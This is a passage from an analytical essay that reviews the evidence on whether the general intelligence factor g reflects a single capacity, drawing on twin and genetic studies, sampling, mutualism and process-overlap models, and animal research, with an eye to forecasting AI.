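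*Generalist Genes* (Plomin, Kovas and Haworth, 2007) used such studies to argue that largely the same genes affect reading, mathematics and other kinds of learning. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* (Trzaskowski, Shakeshaft and Plomin, 2013) reports that genetic correlations between abilities are consistently above 0.50 in more than a dozen studies, while the test scores themselves correlate at about 0.30 on average. Supporters of a common cause would expect abilities to be more closely related genetically than in performance if the single capacity were rooted in biology and schooling and experience made each person's skills more uneven.

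Trzaskowski and his colleagues studied British twins at ages 7 and 12. At 12, the genetic correlation between verbal and nonverbal ability was 0.60. Heritability, the share of differences between people that genes account for, was 0.36 for verbal ability and 0.42 for nonverbal. Multiplying 0.60 by the square roots of these two figures gives 0.23, the part of the correlation between the scores that comes from genes. The full correlation was 0.45, so genes explained about half of it, and home, school and other influences explained the rest. Even a complete genetic explanation would therefore leave much of the positive manifold to account for.

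Twin studies assume that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their abilities. Trzaskowski and colleagues checked their results with a method that avoids this assumption. They took one child from each pair and tested whether unrelated children with slightly more similar DNA also had more similar scores. The genetic correlation was 1.0 at age 12 and 0.31 at age 7, each with a standard error of 0.32. Because the standard errors are so large, these figures are compatible with the twin results but also with many other values.

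The twin evidence also supports narrower abilities. Francesca Procopio and colleagues' meta-analysis of 77 publications, described in PsyPost's *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable*, found substantial genetic influence on specific abilities even apart from general intelligence. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams says it covered more than 747,000 twin comparisons across 11 abilities.

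### What DNA shows about shared variance

de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for g directly in DNA. They used seven tests from UK Biobank, taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people each, and estimated how millions of small DNA differences related to each score. They then calculated the genetic correlations between the tests and fitted a single factor to them, as psychologists do with test scores.

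All the genetic correlations were positive, with an average of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the scores. The genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but its share varied enormously from test to test:

| Test | Share of genetic variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|
| Switching between numbers and letters in order | 95% |
| Planning moves to rearrange hoops on pegs | 73% |
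| Matching symbols to digits | 69% |
| Completing patterns | 68% |
| Verbal and numerical reasoning | 51% |
| Remembering the positions of pairs of cards | 42% |
| Reaction time | 9% |

These are shares of the genetic variance only. In the scores themselves, g accounted for 26.5% of the variance.

The bottom row counts against the simple version of Jensen's idea. Most of the genes for quick reactions turned out to be specific to reaction time. If faster processing were the source of g, they should be largely the same as the genes for other abilities. Two of the tests near the top are also timed, but they require people to switch rules or look things up as well as respond quickly.

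Two abilities can share genes without sharing a mechanism. A gene that affects how nerve cells grow could influence memory in one part of the brain and language in another, even if the two worked separately. Genes could also act on one ability that then helps the others, as when a child who reads easily picks up more vocabulary. Trzaskowski and colleagues concede that a genetic correlation doesn't show the direction of causation.

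De la Fuente and his colleagues examined individual stretches of DNA. If a variant acts through g, it should affect each test roughly in proportion to that test's genetic loading on g. They found 30 places in the genome associated with the general factor. In another analysis, 24 places had effects that did not follow the expected pattern, and three of these were among the 30. So most of the variants they linked to g affect the tests as we would expect if g were a common cause. But a gene with a mild effect on nerve cells everywhere might produce the same pattern, and the researchers write that their discoveries are not enough to determine what causes the positive manifold.

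Thousands of genetic variants affect height, which is a single trait, so the number of genes linked to g is a weaker objection to treating it as one capacity. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* linked 709 genes to general cognitive function.

### Predicting school and job results

*Pathfinder*, which introduces a short online test of g, describes g as the main reason that cognitive tests predict educational and occupational outcomes. Jensen argued more specifically that tests with higher loadings on g tend to predict grades, training results and job performance better, and that once researchers remove g from a battery, what remains usually predicts much less. He thought that if g were only a by-product of how it is calculated, it should not be the part of the scores that best predicts these outcomes.

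The correlation with job performance is probably smaller than psychologists long believed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51 after reviewing decades of research on hiring. Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31 in 2022. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hire, who vary less in ability than applicants do, and researchers had overcorrected for this. By the new estimate, ability tests account for about 10% of the variation in job performance, down from 26%.

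The downward revision concerns how much ability matters at work, so Jensen's pattern could still hold. But the pattern is poor evidence for premise 2, because it would appear even if g were not a single capacity. School results and job performance each combine many kinds of task. By definition, a test with a high g loading correlates with many other tests, so it should predict performance on a mixture of tasks well, whatever causes the correlations.

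Genetic data also suggest that narrower abilities matter for education. De la Fuente and colleagues used DNA to predict how much education people in a separate Scottish sample had. Adding a score for verbal and numerical reasoning to the score for g increased the variance explained by 73%. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) also found that g alone does not account for the genetic link between the seven tests and education.

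### How far premise 2 holds

Newer genetic work makes a single factor look less secure than it did in 2021. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) used 12 cognitive measures from UK Biobank instead of seven. One genetic factor fitted them poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. Three correlated factors scored 0.96. The two most closely related factors, for visuospatial and verbal reasoning, had a genetic correlation of 0.65. A defender of g can put a general factor above the three, but it would explain only part of what each of the three shares with its tests.

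*Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture* (2025) calculates a factor from six traits, including intelligence itself and narrower measures such as processing speed. Intelligence has a loading of 0.992 on this factor. The result seems to support a single factor, but we can learn little from it about what intelligence is, because the factor nearly coincides with an existing intelligence score.

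Brain researchers haven't settled on a mechanism either. *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns* (2024) still lists the parieto-frontal theory alongside a rival network theory and others that involve the whole brain.

The evidence shows that g is more than an accident of how psychologists build tests. The abilities it summarises share many genes, and injuries to some parts of the brain lower performance on many tests at once. This is good evidence that people differ along a broad dimension whose causes are much more basic than schooling, but it doesn't show that g is one capacity. Working memory is the closest candidate for that capacity, yet training it has not raised general ability, and the strongest result for speed turned out to concern a few late stages of processing. Premise 2 is a reasonable but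 unconfirmed hypothesis, and anyone who relies on it to forecast AI is assuming the disputed part. A forecaster who claims only that many abilities tend to improve together needs much less support from the human evidence, and can accept accounts in which g arises from many separate processes.

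## How many separate abilities can produce g

Psychologists have developed three accounts of how test scores could all correlate positively without a single underlying capacity. In the sampling account, different tests draw on some of the same small mental elements. In mutualism, abilities start out independent and help each other grow. In process overlap theory, nearly every test needs some of the processes that control attention, so a weakness in those processes lowers a person's scores on almost all tests. Krakauer observes that supporters of all three accounts accept g as a statistic but deny that it is a capacity. If any of these accounts is right, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false.

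### Sampling

Spearman thought only a general factor could produce the regular order he had found in a table of correlations. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson produced the same order with dice.

Thomson threw 145 dice to imitate one boy sitting ten tests. He counted 109 of them toward one test each and the other 36 toward several tests each, at most five. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

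Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and then applied Spearman's check for a general factor. The check compares the columns of the correlation table and should give a figure near 1 if there is a general factor, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson also calculated the exact correlations for a rival set in which 19 dice counted toward all ten tests. The two tables differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need to test more than 1,000 people to tell them apart.

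Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice beforehand. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that it would still have passed Spearman's check. He concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't show that general ability was real, not that it was a fiction.

In later versions Thomson didn't need a special arrangement. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each varying independently from person to person, and two tests that each draw on 500. On average they will have 250 in common, and the correlation is 250/√(500 × 500) = 0.5. In general, if one test draws on a share p of the N elements and another on a share q, they have pqN in common, and the expected correlation is

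pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

This equals √p times √q, so the two tests behave exactly as if they had loadings of √p and √q on a single factor. The made-up vocabulary and rotation tests in the earlier example had loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. Tests that drew on 81% and 36% of the elements would have the same correlation of 0.54, and Spearman's tetrads would also be equal.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the model and argued that the data don't require Spearman's interpretation. In their version, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a person's mental capacity depends on how many bonds they have. This partly restores premise 2, because people again have more or less of something, even if it is a count of separate things.

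*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, describes three objections to sampling raised by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must share most of their elements, yet they correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare the rest, which is hard to explain if every test draws on elements from all over the mind.

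The last objection is strongest against the random version. If g accounts for about half the variance in a typical test, that test must draw on about half of all the elements, and an injury that destroyed many of them should lower every score. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* raises a more basic problem, that Thomson never specified what the bonds were. Without knowing which elements a test uses, nobody can work out which tests an injury should affect.

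Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies in defense of g that sampling theory is Spearman's theory with general ability divided into small parts. In the random version, any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small amount of general ability. Thomson also assumed that tests differ in how many bonds they use, which he called their richness. Tredoux points out that richness has the same function as a g loading, so chance alone doesn't produce the pattern. Tredoux also asks how a mind would divide a problem into bond-sized parts, keep the bonds from all working on the same part, and combine the results.

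Tredoux is right about the mathematics of the random version, but the criticism doesn't apply to the original dice, since none of them counted toward more than half of the tests. The difference between one g and thousands of bonds also matters for premise 2. If there are thousands, two people with the same overall score may be strong in different elements, and there may be no single thing that either could improve to get better at everything. The question about dividing up problems is harder for Thomson's supporters. They can ignore it if they use bonds only to reproduce correlations, but they have to answer it if they offer bonds as an explanation of how people think.

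*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* treats sampling as a problem of measurement. If psychologists could build tests that each measured only one thing, the correlations between tests would disappear. Such tests appear to be impossible to make, so the tests in every real battery probably overlap somewhat in what they measure, whatever else contributes to the correlations.

### Mutualism

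In 2006, Han van der Maas and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed a different account, which they introduced with an analogy to lakes. Suppose lakes with clearer water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. A biologist could explain this without a general lake factor, because the parts of a healthy lake support one another. A child's abilities may also support one another as they develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory.

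Their model borrows the equations that ecologists use for interacting species. Each ability i has a level xᵢ, which changes over time as follows:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first part describes growth at a speed set by aᵢ, which is quick at first and levels off at a limit Kᵢ. This limit stands for constraints such as the size of the brain system involved. The second part is the help from other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. The limits and speeds differ from person to person, but the couplings M are the same for everyone.

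Growth stops when the two parts cancel out. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ leaves a simple rule, that each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In matrix form, this is x* = (I − M)⁻¹K. The speeds and starting levels do not appear in it, so they don't affect the levels a person ends up with.

With two abilities and a coupling of 0.3 in both directions, x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁. Solving these gives

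x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂)/0.91 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.3K₁)/0.91

Suppose the two limits are independent across people and each has a variance of 1. Leaving out the 0.91, which cancels, each ability has a variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. The covariance between the abilities is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because each limit contributes to both. Their correlation is therefore 0.6/1.09 = 0.55, even though the two limits are uncorrelated.

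With more abilities, much weaker coupling is enough to produce g. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. People with high scores in this simulation have a high average limit, which may come from exceptional memory in one person, exceptional language in another, and a lack of weak spots in a third.

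The simulation also reproduces group factors. When the researchers set the coupling at 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, they needed four factors to fit the scores, with a general factor above them. The equilibrium formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within a group and 0.13 between groups for that setup. Real test batteries show the same pattern, but most have much higher correlations. The positive manifold also persisted when about a fifth of the couplings were negative, so that some abilities hindered each other.

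One weakness of the model is its sensitivity to the coupling. With 16 abilities, a coupling above 1/15, or about 0.067, makes them grow without limit, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Random noise in the equations can prevent this. In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues raised the coupling to 0.065 because they wanted g to appear early in childhood and then stay stable, which they considered the safest reading of the evidence. At that value, the formula gives correlations of about 0.99 between the fully developed abilities. No real test battery has correlations near that high, so the simplest version of the model can't match both the size of adult correlations and this early, stable g.

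In the model, an ability can also have a high g loading either because it helps the others or because they help it. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which one ability strongly helped all the others, and another in which that ability received the most help from the others. It had the highest g loading both times. Working memory's close correlation with g is therefore compatible with either direction of influence.

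### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They kept Thomson's idea that tests overlap and drew on working memory research to specify the overlapping elements. Some processes deal with one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control the rest, for example by switching between tasks, updating what is held in mind or suppressing a distraction. Most questions in most tests need some executive processes, but no single process is needed for all of them.

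*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a formula for the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

P = the product of eˢ/(1 + eˢ) over each kind of process the question needs

S = the sum of a(Θ − b) over the processes of that kind

Θ is the person's strength in one process, b is how difficult the question is for that kind of process, and a is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Strengths in processes of the same kind add up, so an excellent memory for shapes can make up for poor mental rotation. The chances of success for different kinds of process are multiplied together, so strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in another.

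For a question that needs verbal and executive processes, the formula gives:

| Executive S | Verbal S | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 2 | 44% |
| 0 | 4 | 49% |
| 2 | 2 | 78% |

Someone whose executive S is 0 has at most a 50% chance of answering this question correctly, however good her verbal processes are. The same limit would apply to a spatial question with the same executive demands. A few executive processes can therefore limit performance on tests that otherwise have little in common.

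Unlike Thomson's model, the theory accounts for group factors (Burgoyne et al., 2022). All tests draw on the same pool of executive processes, so they all correlate. Verbal tests also draw on the same verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial tests.

Conway, Kovacs and their colleagues used a simulation to check that this would work. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A verbal or spatial question drew on about 6 executive processes and 14 of its own kind, and a reasoning question on about 14 executive processes and 6 of its own kind. The simulated scores fitted a hierarchy with g at the top, and the reasoning factor was most closely related to g. Three measures of separate executive functions each explained about 16% of the variance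 in g.

The theory did less well with real people. Its supporters expect each executive function to explain a part of g that the others don't. Conway and his colleagues reanalysed three datasets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, and found that only one of the three functions did. They blame methodological problems in the earlier studies, and tests of attention are often unreliable. But Frischkorn and colleagues had also found no consistent relation between intelligence and the extra time people needed for executive demands. The processes that are supposed to produce g will remain the least well measured part of the theory until better tests exist.

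The difference between a general ability and a pool of executive processes that every test draws on depends on whether those processes vary independently. The researchers made them independent in the simulation. Some working-memory researchers, including Randall Engle and his colleagues, treat control of attention as one broad ability. If they are right, process overlap comes close to a common-cause account with attention as the cause. If the processes are independent, g is an average of them, and Kovacs and Conway redefine IQ in *What Is IQ?* as an index of separate abilities. Such an index is like the cost of living, which rises when rents or food prices rise but doesn't cause either to rise.

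### Why correlations can't decide

All these models can produce the correlations that psychologists find. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the bonds model and the g model as statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about the brain. The mutualism simulation with equal couplings is also equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. Some versions of mutualism leave a distinctive pattern. For example, no factor model is equivalent to a version in which each ability helps only its neighbours in a circle, but nobody has a strong reason to expect abilities to be arranged that way.

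In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking beyond correlations. Suppose psychologists could remove chance from people's scores on four tests and plot each person as a point, with one axis for each test. The points would all lie along a line if one factor produced the scores, but could lie anywhere if thousands of elements did. Shalizi presents this tentatively, and defenders of g could easily explain points that fall off the line. Most of them accept that people also have lasting skills specific to one test, which would move the points off the line even if g were real.

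Genetic correlations aren't enough to answer the question either, since under mutualism a gene that helps one ability also indirectly helps the others. Better evidence comes from tracking abilities as they grow, and from changing one ability to see how the others respond.

### Growth, training and schooling

Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested mutualism directly in 2017. They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning about patterns, and repeated both about a year and a half later. People who started with a higher score on either test gained more on the other. A model with coupling in both directions fitted the results better than one in which g drove the changes. In 2019 the same group found coupling in children aged 6 to 8.

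This is the best evidence for mutualism, because a theory with a fixed g gives no reason to expect it. But the researchers only observed the differences in vocabulary. A child in a demanding school might pick up words early and reasoning skills later, without either helping the other. An experiment would be much more convincing if it raised vocabulary in a randomly chosen half of a group and then tracked everyone's reasoning for several years.

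Training studies do change one ability on purpose. In the working-memory trials, a gain of 0.8 of a standard deviation on the practised tasks brought less than 0.1 on reasoning or school skills. The models imply different amounts of spread:

| Account | Gain on another test after a gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| g, if practice teaches only the trained task | 0 |
| Mutualism, 16 abilities with coupling 0.05 | 0.13 |
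| Sampling, each test using half of the elements | 0.4 |

The sampling figure assumes that practice strengthens every element the trained task uses. The other test uses half of these elements, so it improves by half as much. The mutualism figure comes from raising the limit of one ability and letting the others settle. Each of the others ends up rising by a sixth as much.

The results clearly count against the sampling figure. Thomson's supporters would have to say that practice improves mainly the elements that only the trained task uses, which is close to how g theorists explain practice. The results can't separate g from mutualism, because the 0.13 effect is small and would take years of further growth to appear in full, while most training lasts weeks. Training might also raise an ability without raising its limit, in which case the mutualism equations imply that the gain will fade. In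 2006 van der Maas and colleagues already expected that training working memory or processing speed might not raise general intelligence, since changing one variable in a complex system often has little effect.

School lasts much longer and has larger effects. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. But school exercises many abilities at once, so they could all improve without any one helping the others.

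A 2015 study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined whether schooling raises g or only particular skills. It followed about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a varied set of tests at around 70. Among people with the same childhood score, those with more schooling did better in old age. The results fit best if schooling had improved particular skills directly, without raising g. A defender of g can take this to suggest that g is something deeper than what schools teach. The finding is less helpful to anyone who uses IQ scores to measure g, because it means a person's IQ can rise while g stays the same.

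### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

In 1927 Spearman compared ordinary children with children then classed as "defective", and proposed that test scores depend less on g as ability rises. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* recounts that he had no explanation, only an analogy with steam engines, which don't go twice as fast on twice the coal. If he was right, correlations between tests should be weaker among more able people. The argument from g would then be weaker at the top of the human range, which is where a forecaster extrapolates from.

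Process overlap offers an explanation. In its formula, raising executive S from −2 to −1 lifts the executive part of the chance of success from 12% to 27%, which more than doubles the overall chance on every question that makes the same demands. Raising it from 2 to 3 lifts that part from 88% to 95%, a relative increase of 8%. Differences in executive processes therefore affect all scores together among people whose executive processes are weak, while the scores of people with strong ones depend more on separate verbal and spatial strengths. Mutualism gives no clear answer, because in the simulations the strength of g rises and then falls during development, and peaks later in less able groups.

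The evidence for the law is mixed. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) reports that a meta-analysis confirmed the overall tendency, but only a little more than half of its studies directly supported the law. Critics complained that the meta-analysis had left out recent studies with newer methods. The effect is small enough that researchers need very large samples to detect it.

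Weaker correlations between able people's scores on different tests are also easy to produce by accident. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, able people all score near the top. Their scores then differ very little, so the correlations look weak even if g matters as much to them as to anyone else. A test with too many hard questions can hide a real difference between the groups by squeezing the scores of less able people together.

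Korneev and colleagues investigated how serious this problem is. They took scores on four tests from more than 11,000 military recruits and built three artificial datasets with similar correlations. Only the first contained a real law of diminishing returns. In the second, they compressed the high scores, as too many easy questions would, and in the third they left out the most able people. A modern method that estimates whether loadings change as g rises couldn't clearly pick out the dataset with the real effect. On one measure, the dataset without the most able people showed a much stronger apparent effect than the dataset with the real one.

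Even if the law were well established, it would not refute g, since Spearman proposed it himself and saw no conflict. It would count against the simplest one-factor model, in which a test has the same loading for everybody. It would also fit process overlap theory, which offers a reason for the pattern, whereas Spearman offered only an analogy with a steam engine.

### What would count against mutualism

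Mutualism makes riskier predictions about infancy. If abilities start out independent, babies should show little sign of g, and their test scores should predict little about adult intelligence. Both predictions seem to be true. A long-running study from 1949 found almost no correlation between test scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, and researchers have replicated this many times. A 2005 study of infants aged 7 and 12 months found much lower correlations between tests than in older children.

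A g theorist can explain the same results. Babies can't take vocabulary or arithmetic tests, so researchers have to measure other things, which may have little to do with adult intelligence. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated growth with a common cause and no coupling, early scores again predicted later ones poorly, because everyone starts low and takes time to approach their limits. Only a strong g factor in infants would distinguish the two accounts, because it would be evidence against mutualism.

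Van der Maas and colleagues say that finding a variable that correlates perfectly with g would damage their account most. The nearest candidate so far is the speed of later brain responses, which Schubert and colleagues found to correlate with g at about 0.9. If that correlation held up in much larger samples, it would be much harder to argue that g summarises many independent limits. It would still be unclear whether fast processing had produced the other abilities or grown along with them. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may need to combine elements of the g, sampling and mutualism accounts. In such an explanation, some processes would matter much more than others, abilities would help each other grow, and tests would unavoidably overlap.

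## Differences between people, breadth of mind and differences between species

Even if psychologists settled what causes g, they might still not know why people can learn engineering, law and chess at all. Premise 3 depends on one thing explaining both g and this ability. This is easy to assume because people use "general intelligence" for three things: g, which describes how the members of a population differ; the breadth of a single mind; and whatever humans have that chimpanzees lack.

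### Why g doesn't measure breadth

Imagine a population of four people who are good at everything:

| | Words | Sums | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Ben | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| Cara | 88 | 92 | 88 |
| Dan | 88 | 88 | 92 |

All four can do all three kinds of task, but every correlation between the tests is exactly 0, so a factor analysis would yield no g.

If some pocket calculators differed only in the speed of their chips, the numbers of additions, multiplications and square roots they completed in a minute would correlate at 1. A single factor would account for all the variance, yet none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. A factor analysis wouldn't show this limit even if a vocabulary test were added, because every calculator would score zero. A correlation can't be calculated for a test on which all the scores are the same, so the test would drop out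 of the analysis.

Psychologists calculate g from the ways people differ, so tasks that everyone can do don't affect it either. Nearly all adults can follow a simple conversation or find their way around their own home, so an easy test of either would contribute nothing to g. Much of the breadth of the human mind consists of such shared abilities. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore describe g as a feature of a population sample, which doesn't measure how general any one agent is.

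Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe how a population of broad minds could have uncorrelated scores. Individuals who can learn almost anything may grow up in different circumstances and practise different skills until those skills become automatic. Some apes, for example, learn to see a stick as a possible tool, while others of the same species never do. Burkart and colleagues think that a small sample of people from very different cultures, such as industrial societies and hunter-gatherer bands, could easily show no correlation between skills. Researchers have found g in 31 non-Western countries, but this doesn't contradict the argument because they analysed each sample separately.

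### Differences between people and changes in one person

Premise 3 is also a claim about how one mind changes as it gains ability. The psychometricians Peter Molenaar and Denny Borsboom, each with colleagues, have argued that a factor found by comparing people need not describe any one person's mind or how it changes.

Suppose three students take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test in autumn and again in spring:

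| | Vocabulary, autumn | Arithmetic, autumn | Vocabulary, spring | Arithmetic, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Student 2 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| Student 3 | 85 | 75 | 75 | 85 |

In each term, the three students' scores on the two tests correlate at 1. But each student has a fixed number of study hours and shifts some of them from vocabulary to arithmetic between autumn and spring, so each gains ten points in arithmetic and loses ten in vocabulary. The perfect correlation across students therefore does not imply that a student who improves in arithmetic will also improve in vocabulary.

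Molenaar's strict condition for the two patterns to match is that everyone changes according to the same rules and that those rules stay the same over time. People who are growing up or learning something new don't meet the second part.

Real abilities don't usually trade off as neatly as in this example. A capacity that differs between people could also be the one that grows within each person. But showing this requires following people over time or changing one of their abilities, and the evidence from such studies is mixed. Kievit's group found that vocabulary and reasoning helped each other grow. However, training people's working memory barely improved their other abilities.

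### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks g is the wrong concept for AI. He argues that someone building the first aircraft should ask how birds stay in the air, which is much more useful than calculating a "Fly-Q" from how individual pigeons differ in speed and turning radius. Similarly, someone who wants to understand general AI should ask what separates humans from chimpanzees, which have brains about a third the size of ours and can learn far fewer kinds of things.

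Yudkowsky concedes that g is some evidence for a general capacity, since without one there would probably be no IQ either. He also counts the mathematician John von Neumann as some evidence, because von Neumann was more productive across several disciplines than his academic contemporaries. But he considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees a much stronger hint, since the same species landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

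The concession matters even less if mutualism or sampling is plausible, because both can produce g without a general capacity. If g were certain to appear when people had such a capacity and 80% likely to appear when they didn't, finding g should raise an undecided person's confidence that the capacity exists from 50% to only about 56%.

Yudkowsky himself attributes human breadth to the large amount of hidden mental work shared by tasks that look unrelated. In his example, steering a ship and working in a smithy both require people to plan in stages and correct their movements as they go, so a brain that became better at planning and correction would become better at both tasks. He expects that several changes were involved, including new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones and a larger brain. This explanation is closer to the weaker version of the argument, in which many shared ingredients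 improve together, than to premise 2.

One difficulty is that humans and chimpanzees differ in many ways at once. In a 2007 study that Burkart and colleagues describe, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but did better on social tasks, such as learning from others and understanding their intentions.

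Two-year-olds are a poor guide to what adults can do, but the result fits a narrower explanation of human success, in which people are unusually good at learning from one another and get much of their breadth from what earlier generations worked out. Burkart and colleagues favour a theory of this kind. In a commentary on their article, the psychologists David Estes and Karen Bartsch argue that language and the ability to understand other minds can explain much of the human advantage. If they are right, a fairly specialised ability had very general effects, and researchers looking for what humans have that chimpanzees lack might not find a general problem-solving capacity.

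### g in other animals

Researchers have looked for g in pigeons. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) used a battery of cognitive tests, partly because pigeons, humans and other primates often take similar tests.

Mice are the best-studied animals. According to Burkart and colleagues, the first component usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in their scores on tasks such as finding a way through a maze or telling smells apart. Most of the studies used fewer than 100 mice, but in one with 241, the first component accounted for 38%. Another, with 60 mice, found no g.

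The evidence from primates is thinner. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, but they tested only 22 animals on 11 tasks (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009). Results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010, Herrmann and her colleagues reanalysed their data on 106 chimpanzees and 105 children and found no single factor in either group. Since human adults reliably show g, the result for the children could mean that the method was at fault, or that g is weak early in life, as mutualism implies. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the same tasks and found a general factor with a heritability of about 0.53.

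Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures instead of using factor analysis. The mean correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

A correlation of 0.185 is compatible with a component that accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance, though it sounds much weaker. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.185, the first component accounts for 35% of the variance, while a common factor accounts for only 18.5%. That is less than half the 40% typical for people.

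Animal tests are also noisy, which lowers the measured correlations. If luck accounted for half the variation in each test, the true average correlation would be 0.37. Other influences could raise the correlations, because a calm or hungry animal may do well on every test. Louis Matzel and his colleagues checked for this in 43 mice and found that fear, general activity and physical fitness did not explain g, although mice that explored more tended to score higher.

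Mice also provide some of the better evidence that a change in one ability can affect others. In an experiment with 29 mice, training their working memory raised their general scores, mostly by improving their ability to ignore distractions. The effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention. Premise 3 requires this pattern, but the sample was very small, and the much larger human studies did not find it.

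A mouse can't learn engineering however high its g, so a general factor in mice is evidence that g can exist without anything like human breadth. In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' article, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch say they expect to find g in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence, because random mutations usually do harm. A mutation that affects several abilities tends to make all of them worse. Individuals that carry more such mutations will do worse on most tests, even if every test depends on a separate specialised mechanism.

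### Comparing species

Burkart and colleagues use a capital G for a factor that describes differences between species. The evidence for G among primates is stronger than the evidence for g within most animal species. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of laboratory experiment, including tests of detours, tool use and learning after a rule was reversed. They compared 24 groups of primates, most of them genera, and a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings.

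In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues analysed records of observed behaviour in 62 primate species. The records covered five kinds of behaviour: innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. In earlier work on 116 species, the correlations between innovation, learning from others and tool use were about 0.6.

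Reader's factor also correlated with Deaner's, although Reader's came from recorded behaviour and Deaner's from laboratory experiments. This agreement is more persuasive than the size of either factor, as it is with human test batteries.

Studies that test individual animals from several species have had less success in finding a general factor. *A Modular Mind?*, by Federica Amici and colleagues (2012), used data on 99 animals from seven primate species across 17 tasks and found no general factor within or between species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in the individual scores may have hidden one. The seven species included all four nonhuman great apes, which are probably close to one another in G, so differences in their particular habits could have outweighed differences in G.

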